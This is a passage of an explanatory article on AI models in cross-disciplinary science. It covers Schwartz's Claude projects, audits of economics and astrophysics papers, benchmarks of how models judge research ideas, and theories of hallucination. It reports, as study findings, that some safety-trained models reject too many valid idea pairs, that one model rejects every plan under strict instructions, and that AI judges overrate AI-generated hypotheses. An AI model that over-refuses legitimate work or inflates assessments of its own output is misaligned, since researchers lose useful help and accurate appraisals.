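The true value of x₁₀₀ is very close to 6. A computer that keeps the usual 16 digits gives exactly 100, because the rounding error grows about seventeenfold at each step. BootLoops handles this with ball arithmetic, a technique from numerical analysis that stores every number as a range certain to contain the true value. At 16 digits the range for x₁₀₀ becomes infinitely wide, so the user can see that the answer is worthless. The program then adds digits until the range is narrow enough, and gives 6.0000000160995649.

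Few people outside numerical analysis use ball arithmetic. Schwartz applies it to published figures such as those for ozone in outdoor air, which United States law limits to 70 parts per billion. The regulation truncates a three-year statistic to a whole number instead of rounding it, so a site with a value of 70.7 would count as 70 and meet the standard. Rounding would give 71, and the site would fail. For sites this close to the limit, a small error in an earlier step could change whether they meet the standard.

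Some problems require searching every possible case, but a bug could make a program skip some cases and still report a complete search. The instructions that come with BootLoops recommend hiding an artificial answer among the cases and checking that the program finds it.

### Thirty-six preprints in three months

Schwartz prompted Claude to look for other problems that the toolkit could solve. DeepTech reports that he and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidates and produced 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. The fields include physics, biology, economics and linguistics, where one project assembled a database of the stress rules of 6,072 languages. Zinner (2026) notes in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that Schwartz described all 36 as still being explored and verified, so the number is better evidence of how quickly researchers can attempt transfers than of how many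 will work.

One project concerned tropical forests. In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that chance alone might explain which tree species become common and which die out. In this neutral theory, births, deaths and migration are random, and no species has an advantage. In 2005 Rampal Etienne derived an equation for testing the theory against counts of real trees, but it took too much computation for large forests, so ecologists usually approximated it with simulations.

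The calculation has the same general form as the evidence integrals, and Claude carried it out for Barro Colorado Island in Panama, one of the most closely studied tropical forests. The mix of species there was changing 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows. Schwartz took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist and expert on the theory. O'Dwyer admired the technique but said the finding would probably "be met with a shrug by many ecologists". They already knew that chance alone could not account for a real forest, though they had not known the exact figure.

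O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what was left, since competition and differences between species should show up there. He, Schwartz and Claude then built a simple model of tree life history. It fits the data from Panama well, and the team is trying to extend it to other forests. Claude had done nearly all the work up to the point of asking whether anyone would care, but the project became worth pursuing because O'Dwyer changed the question.

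A genetics project went similarly. In 1992, researchers proposed a formula for how natural selection affects the frequency of rare mutations, but ordinary computer arithmetic failed on it when selection was strong and samples were large. Claude solved the formula exactly and applied the solution to gnomAD, a public database with protein-coding DNA from about 730,000 people. It described the results very enthusiastically. Schwartz could not tell whether the enthusiasm was justified, so he wrote to three biologists and eventually brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard.

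Desai thought the mathematics was good but the question was not very interesting. He suggested studying pairs of mutations that lie near each other on a chromosome. Claude borrowed several more tools, including one from computer-assisted proofs in pure mathematics, and analysed 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 people from the Gambia. The pairs did not follow the pattern predicted by the standard model of ancestry. DeepTech reports that gene conversion, in which a short stretch of DNA is copied from one chromosome onto its partner, could explain about 95% of the discrepancy. If that is right, it matters well beyond this project, because most classical analyses of linked mutations leave out gene conversion. Geneticists use these analyses to reconstruct the history of ancient populations and to locate genes involved in disease.

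Another project used a method from outside physics and mathematics. According to WATTBA's *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, a Dutch news report, the team took every sunspot on record since 1874 and applied survival analysis, which doctors and demographers use to calculate the risk of death at each age. The method calculates what share of the sunspots that reach a given age vanish soon afterwards. The longer a sunspot has lasted, the more likely it is to disappear, whereas a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour does not depend on its age.

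The introduction to Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026) describes the early connections to other fields as often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". Zinner recounts that Claude tended to choose old, much-cited debates, and that in almost every project outside physics an expert had to redirect the work before it became interesting. This tendency fits Rahaman's finding that models favour the dense parts of the literature, since an old controversy leaves plenty of text behind even if specialists lost interest in it years ago.

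Claude also needed prodding inside physics. It kept to integrals whose answers involve logarithms and related functions until Schwartz pushed it to try elliptic integrals, which are much harder. As far as he knew, nobody had solved one purely by his preferred method, the bootstrap, which narrows down the possible answers until only one is left. The method was sound, but the knowledge it needed was scattered across several fields. Claude extended its tools to elliptic integrals within weeks, so it had been able to use that knowledge all along but had not tried until Schwartz pushed it.

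The project has drawn few outside reactions. *Science* magazine covered it in October 2026. WATTBA cites a comment to the magazine from Georgia Channing of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that physicists rarely spend months reading a subject such as linguistics to look for methods. Her comment helps explain why the gaps exist but does not assess the 36 manuscripts. O'Dwyer and Desai did assess the work, and their candour about the first results is reassuring, but both then joined the project. Anthropic paid for the project and published Schwartz's account. Independent specialists in the target fields have not yet assessed most of the results.

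### A question about random walks, open since 1939

One result in the *BootLoops* paper settles an old question in mathematics. Imagine a particle that hops at random between the points of a cubic grid, with rates a, b and c along the three axes. The probability that it comes back to its starting point depends on the Watson integral:

W = (1/π³) ∫₀^π ∫₀^π ∫₀^π dθ₁ dθ₂ dθ₃ / (w − a cos θ₁ − b cos θ₂ − c cos θ₃)

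In 1939 George Watson found a formula for the case in which all three rates are equal. Mathematicians later found formulas for cases in which two are equal. Each of these formulas is a product of two complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that first came up in calculating the length of an ellipse. Nobody knew whether a similar formula existed when all three rates were different.

The proof that none exists uses differential equations. A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order 2, meaning that its highest derivative is the second. Such an equation has two independent solutions. If u₁ and u₂ solve one equation and v₁ and v₂ solve another, then any solution of the first times any solution of the second is a combination of the four functions u₁v₁, u₁v₂, u₂v₁ and u₂v₂. The product therefore satisfies an equation of order 4 at most. Multiplying the product by an algebraic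 factor does not raise the order.

Annihilator, the program that Claude had written for Feynman integrals, found a differential equation of order 5 for the Watson integral, and computer algebra proved that no equation of lower order exists. A product of two elliptic integrals would satisfy an equation of order 4, so the Watson integral can't be such a product when the three rates are different and have no special relation to one another. The symmetries of the equation's solutions also rule out every formula built from solutions of second-order equations.

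The proof thus uses a tool for predicting particle collisions to answer a question about random walks. Anyone can check its central identity by differentiating it, without using a language model. It is harder to say how much of the idea was Claude's, and humans set the targets throughout the project. Schwartz is writing up the result with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm.

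### Rerunning 4,452 economics articles

Schwartz's forest and genetics projects were chosen from hundreds of candidates, so they can't show how common method gaps are. An economics project gives a better idea because it included every article it could get. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected 4,452 replication packages, which contain the data and code behind articles published in five leading economics journals since 2000. The packages included about 30,000 programs, and the workflow translated the code from commercial software such as Stata and MATLAB into open-source languages.

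The workflow first reran each article's calculations and compared the results with the published numbers. It then looked for better ways to do the calculations. In 1,535 articles it found improvements that any good software engineer might have made, such as compiling the code. In 1,324 articles, or about 30%, it found method gaps in the strict sense, which are improvements that drew on known results in mathematics or computing, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation.

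In 308 of those articles, the known result made a calculation more than ten times as fast, and often more accurate. The speedup need not have changed any conclusion, but it matters more where a slow calculation had forced researchers to simplify their model or test fewer variations. In 923 articles, the workflow also suggested an extension to the original analysis, though only economists in the relevant specialty can judge how many of those extensions are worthwhile.

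In the comparison with published numbers, the workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total. A flag means that at least one number did not match, possibly because the article contains an error, the package is incomplete, or the model misread a table. Translating a program into another language can also change its output slightly, for instance when the two languages generate random numbers differently.

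Even a very accurate workflow could flag many articles that have no errors. Suppose every article contained 500 numbers, all correct, and the workflow wrongly flagged 0.3% of them. The chance that an article had no flags would be 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%, so about 78% of the articles would be flagged even though none had an error. These figures are invented, and the true rate of false flags may be far lower. But without knowing that rate, we can't estimate how many of the 3,460 flagged articles contain errors.

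Schwartz and colleagues write of discrepancies rather than errors, and say their figures come from a continuing project that has checked appendices less completely than articles. They also see reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. Their abstract and introduction do not give the number of flags a person has confirmed, and the 78% will remain hard to interpret until somebody checks a random sample by hand.

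A less careful audit shows what can go wrong. In November 2026 a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

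Greg Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a study of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies changes over time. Claude had objected to the statement that the study's simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Claude's correction relied heavily on one calibration of the measurements, which astronomers generally avoid doing because every calibration is known to be uncertain. Claude knew enough astrophysics to write a plausible objection but missed a convention that specialists take for granted.

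Torrey checked too few claims to give an error rate, and Durrett does not say that all 872 were wrong. The economics flags should be more reliable because most of them compare two numbers, while the astrophysics audit relied on Claude to judge whether a paper's conclusions were justified.

### Where a wrong answer is easy to reject

Schwartz's best-supported results come from problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A Feynman integral may take weeks to solve, but checking the solution against an independent calculation to 30 digits is quick. Quick checks let a model make many mistakes along the way without doing much harm.

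Suppose a model gets a problem right in 5 of 100 attempts. A test that rejects every wrong answer would leave only the 5 right ones. If a human reviewer checked the same attempts and caught 90% of the wrong answers, 9 or 10 wrong answers would get through along with the 5 right ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Most sciences have no such test. Swanson's suggestion about fish oil, for example, needed a trial with patients. A model can now propose hypotheses of that kind much faster than anyone can run trials, so checking them becomes the bottleneck. Exact calculation is also of limited help with earlier steps in a project. If a biologist chooses the wrong model of how DNA changes, a program will correctly calculate the evidence for that model to any number of digits, but this won't fix the choice of model.

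## Can a model tell a good cross-field idea from a bad one?

Researchers can test only a few of the links that models propose, so someone has to choose which ones. Older software did this poorly, ranking fish oil only 1,025th for Raynaud's phenomenon. A language model has more information to use because it can consider what the papers propose as well as the words they share.

### Real pairs and random pairs

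*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 335 recent papers that each combine two disciplines. Two annotators had to agree on every paper, and they identified the earlier papers from different disciplines whose ideas it combined. For example, a paper on diagnosing brain tumours in children draws on a medical review of such tumours and a computer science paper about training neural networks to identify them.

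The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model reads a paper's title and abstract and decides whether the paper combines disciplines. In the second, it reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and decides whether combining them would give a new and feasible interdisciplinary idea. In the third, it sees one paper from a real pair and tries to find the partner in a list of about 30 papers, the rest of which are random.

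Shen and colleagues give the number of models as ten but report results for twelve. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Shen and colleagues scored the yes-or-no tasks with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. For "yes" answers, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "yes" cases that the model answers "yes". F1 for "no" answers works the same way. The correct answer was "no" about ten times as often as "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 0.48.

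For the search task, they divided 1 by the partner's position in the model's ranking, so that first place counts 1 and fourth place 0.25. A random order would average about 0.13. These are the ranges when the models had no worked examples to follow:

| Task | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an interdisciplinary paper | 0.47–0.61 | 0.49–0.63 | 0.48 |
| Tell real pairs from random pairs in different disciplines | 0.67–0.81 | 0.25–0.56 | 0.48 |
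| Tell real pairs from pairs in one subfield | 0.37–0.59 | 0.15–0.56 | 0.48 |
| Find a paper's real partner | 0.59–0.66 | 0.45–0.64 | 0.13 |

The models were clearly better at comparing candidates than at judging a single pair. When both papers in a wrong pair came from the same subfield, seven of the twelve models did worse than a program that always answers "no". Some of those pairs might lead to good research, but it couldn't be interdisciplinary as the instructions defined the term.

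### How many approved pairs are real?

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash approved nearly all the real pairs but rejected only about 42% of the random ones from different disciplines. If it judged ten such random pairs for every real one, only about 15% of the pairs it approved would be real. If it approved every pair, 9% would be.

Those rates match Gemini's score when its instructions included three worked examples. Without the examples, Gemini scored 0.666, which implies that it rejected about 77% of the random pairs and that about 30% of the pairs it approved were real. The examples apparently made it more lenient, and the reason may have been that two of the three showed a pair to approve, which could imply that most pairs are good.

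In a real search, good combinations are probably much rarer than 1 in 11. If only 1 pair in 100 were good, about 4% of the pairs Gemini approved would be good when it was given no examples, and less than 2% when it was given examples. A researcher would still have to read dozens of bad suggestions to find a good one.

These figures treat every random pair as a bad idea, but three people who checked 70 of them judged that 5.8% could plausibly form a valid combination. At that rate, ten random pairs would contain 0.58 good ones on average. If Gemini approved all of those, good pairs would make up 23% of its approvals instead of 15%.

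A bigger problem is that most random pairs are too easy to reject, since no researcher would consider combining them. The serious mistakes come from ideas that look reasonable to an outsider but that a specialist knows will fail, and random sampling rarely produces those. The real pairs are also flawed, because they are only combinations that somebody turned into a paper. The nine annotators who chose them were students, mostly from engineering and AI, some still undergraduates.

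### Why did reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which usually helps. Here they did about as well as the others at recognising interdisciplinary papers but much worse at judging pairs. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3, which are built on the same base. V3 scored 0.769 against random pairs from different disciplines, and R1 scored 0.526.

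Shen and colleagues suggest that reasoning imposes constraints that hinder a creative task. They also link each model's mistakes to its post-training. Models trained mainly to be helpful tended to approve too many pairs, while models trained with more emphasis on safety, such as Claude Sonnet 4, tended to reject too many. However, the dozen models in this comparison differ in many other ways, and the paper describes o4-mini as too strict in one place and too lenient in another.

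The gap could also have more ordinary explanations. Three of the five reasoning models were small ones from OpenAI, so size may account for part of it. Shen and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a reasoning model may reach that limit before it gives a verdict. A model that thinks for longer about whether two papers could be combined may also find more ways to combine them. Repeating the test with large current models and no tight limit would help to separate these explanations.

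### Stricter instructions

Newer models have similar trouble with research plans inside a single field. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each paper's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. A plan counted as strong or weak based on the soundness scores that ICLR's reviewers had given the full paper.

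On average, the models approved 92% of the strong plans and 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, approval fell to 36% for strong plans and 20% for weak ones. The gap went from 18 percentage points to 16, so the stricter instructions mostly made the models reject more plans, without making them better at telling strong plans from weak ones.

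The averages hide large differences. GPT-5.4 did best under the ordinary instructions, approving 75% of the strong plans and 35% of the weak ones, but it rejected every plan under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict instructions, approving 66% of the strong plans and 28% of the weak ones. Anyone using a model to filter ideas should therefore test the exact prompt on ideas of known quality.

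The reviewers had seen each paper's results, but the models had not. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged weak. There is plenty of training text about machine learning, so there is little reason to expect models to show better judgement in less familiar fields.

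### What group leaders found interesting

In a small study, Shen and colleagues asked scientists, rather than models, to judge ideas that models had generated. They sent researchers proposals for combining their own published work with someone else's. Of the 80 ratings for interest on a five-point scale, 30 were a 4 or 5 and 37 were a 1 or 2.

A much larger trial used SciMuse, a system that proposes collaborations between two researchers. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes how it works, and *PNAS* published the study in November 2026. Gu and Krenn built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts from more than 58 million papers, linking concepts that appeared together in a title or abstract. SciMuse takes one concept from each researcher's recent work and gives the pair to GPT-4, along with the titles of some of the researchers'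 papers. GPT-4 then drafts several ways of combining the concepts, criticises them, and writes up a project.

In January 2024, 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,451 of these ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Each idea paired the rater with an unnamed colleague. The average rating was 2.40, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas (24.9%) received a 4 or 5, which may be enough to justify the few minutes a group leader spends reading them.

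The network did not make the ideas more interesting. GPT-4 produced a third of the suggestions from the paper titles alone, and their average interest rating was 2.41. The average was 2.45 for suggestions based on random concept pairs from the network, and 2.35 for those based on pairs that Gu and Krenn's software predicted would attract many citations.

Ideas were rated less interesting as the distance between the two researchers' subjects grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.22, where −1 would mean that interest always fell as distance rose and 0 would mean no relationship. Plenty of distant pairings still scored well. The trend may not even be caused by crossing fields, because the rater was always one of the two researchers, so a more distant idea was also further from the rater's own work. Gu and Krenn point out that only ratings by people outside the proposed collaboration could separate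 the two effects. Until someone collects those, a low rating for a distant idea could mean that the idea is poor or just that the rater doesn't know the other subject.

The raters were volunteers, and 104 of the 110 came from natural science institutes. GPT-4 is also old now. Gu and Krenn later ran a small comparison in which six group leaders in physics-related fields rated ideas without knowing where they came from. They gave a 4 or 5 to 25% of GPT-4's ideas, 29% of ideas by experienced doctoral students, and 33% of GPT-5.2's ideas. With only 100 to 160 ideas from each source, these differences could easily be due to chance. The students also had just ten minutes per idea and no internet, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with a scientist who has thought about a problem for a month.

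Gu and Krenn also tested whether a model could predict the ratings. They showed GPT-4o thousands of pairs of ideas, asked which of the two the rater would find more interesting, and combined its answers into a ranking. The ranking placed an idea the rater had found interesting above one the rater had not about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the top five ideas, about 46% were interesting, compared with 24% overall. GPT-4o was therefore far from reliable, but someone who read only the top few ideas in its ranking would find interesting ones at roughly twice the overall rate.

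### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

A good judge of ideas also has to recognise when an expected connection is absent. The claim that there is no connection, for example that fish oil makes no difference to Raynaud's, is called a null hypothesis. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how often models propose null hypotheses. They had models generate hypotheses about puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then invited the preprints' authors to judge them. The 6,749 scientists who took part provided 25,139 sets of ratings, covering how novel, feasible and likely to be true a hypothesis was, and how willing they were to pursue it.

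The current version of the paper, from December 2026, only partly supports the title of an earlier version, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Ordinary models tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own. On negation, every model proposed null hypotheses far less often than the human authors did, though the models did propose some.

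The authors had an advantage, since they had often seen preliminary results that hinted at no effect. The gap persisted when Bao and colleagues gave the models more information or access to the web. They think the training text is partly responsible. Journals publish few null results, and knowledge of what has failed tends to stay in notebooks, rejected grant applications and lab conversations. If so, the problem could be especially serious for work between fields. An insider may know that several groups have quietly tried an idea and given up, but the link will look unexplored to an outsider or a model.

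The scientists also had biases. They preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them. They all knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of this reluctance.

Automated judges did not solve the problem. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that the scientists had rated differently and checked whether a judge rated the same one higher. A judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini with web research agreed with the scientists 55% of the time on probability but only 43% on novelty, which is worse than chance. Judges of this kind gave most hypotheses fairly high marks and rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. A research system that both generates and grades ideas could therefore overrate its own output.

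Bao and colleagues got better results by training a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings to predict which of two hypotheses the scientists would prefer. In biology, it was right 69% of the time on novelty and 67% on probability. Human experts often disagree with one another too. When Bao and colleagues compared conference reviewers' preferences between pairs of papers, two reviewers agreed only 61% of the time. But the trained model has learned the field's current preferences, so it will reproduce whatever prejudices the field has about ideas from outside.

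All these hypotheses concerned puzzles from the raters' own papers, so the survey did not test transfer between fields. It also used general-purpose models and a single round of generation. The discoveries of 2026 came from a different process. Schwartz's result on the Watson integral was a proof of absence, although people chose the target. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratory tests confirmed. In mathematics, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades.

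These successes don't contradict the survey, since a cheap, reliable test can pick out one excellent idea from many conventional ones. Bao and colleagues accept that models may occasionally propose something exceptional. Average quality matters more in biomedicine because, as Zitnik points out, each test there is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

Automation may eventually make some of those tests cheaper. A German trade-press report, *KI-Wissenschaftler stellt eigenständig biologische Hypothesen auf und testet sie im Labor*, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms hypotheses about baker's yeast, then plans and analyses the experiments itself. Yeast is much easier to study than patients with Raynaud's because it grows quickly and the experiments don't need approval from an ethics committee.

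### When researchers carried out the ideas

Ratings can show whether scientists would want to pursue an idea, but someone has to do the research to find out how well ratings predict results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 natural language processing researchers to do this and gave each a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24.

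The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and wrote a short paper on what they found. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues compared these reviews with scores that the same ideas had received in an earlier study, before anyone had tried them. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
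|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher on all four measures before the experiments, but scored the human ideas higher on all four afterwards. With so few projects, that final lead could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Scores from before the experiments were generally a poor guide to scores afterwards. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the other AI ideas afterwards.

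Some features of the trial may have counted against the AI ideas. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. They could adjust details such as the choice of data, but not the central method. In ordinary research, people repair a weak idea as they go, as James O'Dwyer and Michael Desai did when they redirected Schwartz's forest and genetics projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024. The trial covered one field, in which an experiment needs only a computer, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on ideas that join two disciplines.

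An easier check is whether a system could have predicted combinations that researchers later tried. Rahaman applied this check to the method of finding workable but unlikely combinations in papers on language models. Using only data from before 2025, the method selected less than 1% of the possible combinations. Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were 36 times as common in this selection as expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best result was about three times chance. The method can therefore anticipate some of what researchers will do. But the check counts a good combination as a miss if nobody tried it in 2025, even though Rahaman designed the method to find ideas that researchers would overlook.

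## Why do models invent answers where their training text is thin?

A good idea for connecting two fields can still fail because a fact behind it is false. When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes one up. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

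### Facts that follow no rule

The main statistical explanation concerns arbitrary facts, a term *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses for facts that a learner could not work out from anything else in the training text. The paper's example is a post saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A systematic fact, by contrast, follows from a rule. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written that down.

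Every science has some facts that follow from rules, such as the steps of a statistical method, and others that don't, such as the dose in a particular trial or the number of trees on a particular plot. A model might therefore explain a method correctly and then invent the study that first used it.

A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of times facts appear in the data, counting repeats. Kalai and Vempala and several later papers call singletons "monofacts".

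### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training text. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If we set aside one fact mention at random from a field's training text, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the remaining mentions is exactly the singleton rate, the share of mentions whose fact appears only once. If mentions are independent of one another, the next mention from the same source has almost the same chance of containing a fact that is absent from the full text. The singleton rate therefore estimates the share of future mentions that will concern facts the training text never contained.

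The algebra agrees. Suppose fact i makes up a share pᵢ of everything the source produces. After N mentions, the expected singleton rate is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1)

and the expected chance that the next mention concerns an unseen fact is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term. This factor is very close to 1 for a rare fact, and common facts add almost nothing to either sum.

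Suppose the training text has 10,000 fact mentions from a dense field and 500 from a sparse one, and each field has 200 singletons. The singleton rate is then 2% for the dense field and 40% for the sparse one. If someone collected more text from each source, about 2% of the new mentions from the dense field would concern unseen facts, compared with about 40% from the sparse field.

The singleton rate depends on how often the text repeats each fact, so even a small field can have a low one. If those 500 mentions repeated the same 20 facts, the rate would be close to zero. Adding text does not always lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

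### From missing facts to false statements

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the source its text came from. In the sparse field, about 40% of new mentions would concern unseen facts, so a model that matches the source well will put about 40% of its probability on statements it has never seen. If the facts are arbitrary, it can't tell which of those statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 possible wrong dates. Nearly all of the 40% therefore goes to false statements.

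Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem about answering questions. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of plausible ones and independent of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. The training data contain no errors, and users ask the same mix of questions that the data do. Then, whatever learning method the developers use, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

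error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364, so the term 2/m subtracts only about half a percentage point.

The next term allows for luck in which facts the training data include, and is large unless N is huge. It is about 3.2 when N is 500 and 0.9 when N is 10,000, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for either imaginary field, and the 2% and 40% are only estimates. If the sparse field had 100 million mentions and the same singleton rate, the term would shrink to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model would have to get at least 38% of answers wrong. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, for a model that generates statements without being given a question, has a smaller allowance for luck.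 Applied to the 500 mentions alone, it gives a minimum of roughly 10%.

Calibration has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. It concerns only the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, taken together, and δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often the training source does. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model produced these answers too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the training penalty.

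Kalai and colleagues derive the bound by comparing writing with checking. Any language model can serve as a checker that accepts a statement when the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose the checker is tested on a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, less the small corrections above. If the statements give birthdays that weren't in the training text, the checker can do no better than chance and will be wrong half the time. The same model will therefore be wrong nearly every time it writes one of those birthdays.

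### What the bound leaves out

The bound doesn't apply to systematic facts, and models get some of those wrong for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling out the word letter by letter. More training examples of that exact question might also have helped.

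The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a stored list and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, although most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for answering "I don't know".

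The arithmetic also assumes that a model answers from memory. A model that can search may find a document containing a fact that appeared only once in its training text, or never. Search helps less in a field whose papers are not online, and when it finds nothing, the model must again either guess or decline to answer.

Invented citations, perhaps the best-known hallucinations, fit the theory poorly. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few papers should therefore be singletons, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent any. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Singletons could be a larger part of the problem in a field whose journals are mostly offline or missing from the big indexes, but the theory alone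 isn't enough to establish that.

Two of the assumptions probably make the bound too optimistic for work between fields. Real training text contains errors, and a sparse field may have few independent sources to outnumber a mistake. Users also ask a different mix of questions than the training text contains. A researcher exploring a sparse field may ask dozens of questions about things its literature mentions once. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail.

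### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing the actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

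They then fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on invented biographies. Again, models hallucinated less when the training data repeated facts more often. In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, with no lasting loss of accuracy. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts it had learned, so it assigned less probability to uncertain ones. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

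These experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions more than their exact values. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination changed with the model and the data. T5 and GPT-2 are also tiny and old by current standards. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data, let alone count how often each fact appears in all its wordings.

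### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

The statistical argument leaves out what happens inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs of whether a model could recall facts about something. They studied Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the long lists of numbers inside a model into features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many have a meaning that people can recognise.

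Ferrando and colleagues asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. In all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For instance, the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

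The researchers artificially turned up the features to test whether they affected the model's answers. When they turned up the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly every question, including one about a famous player. When they turned up the known-name feature, it refused slightly less often and invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

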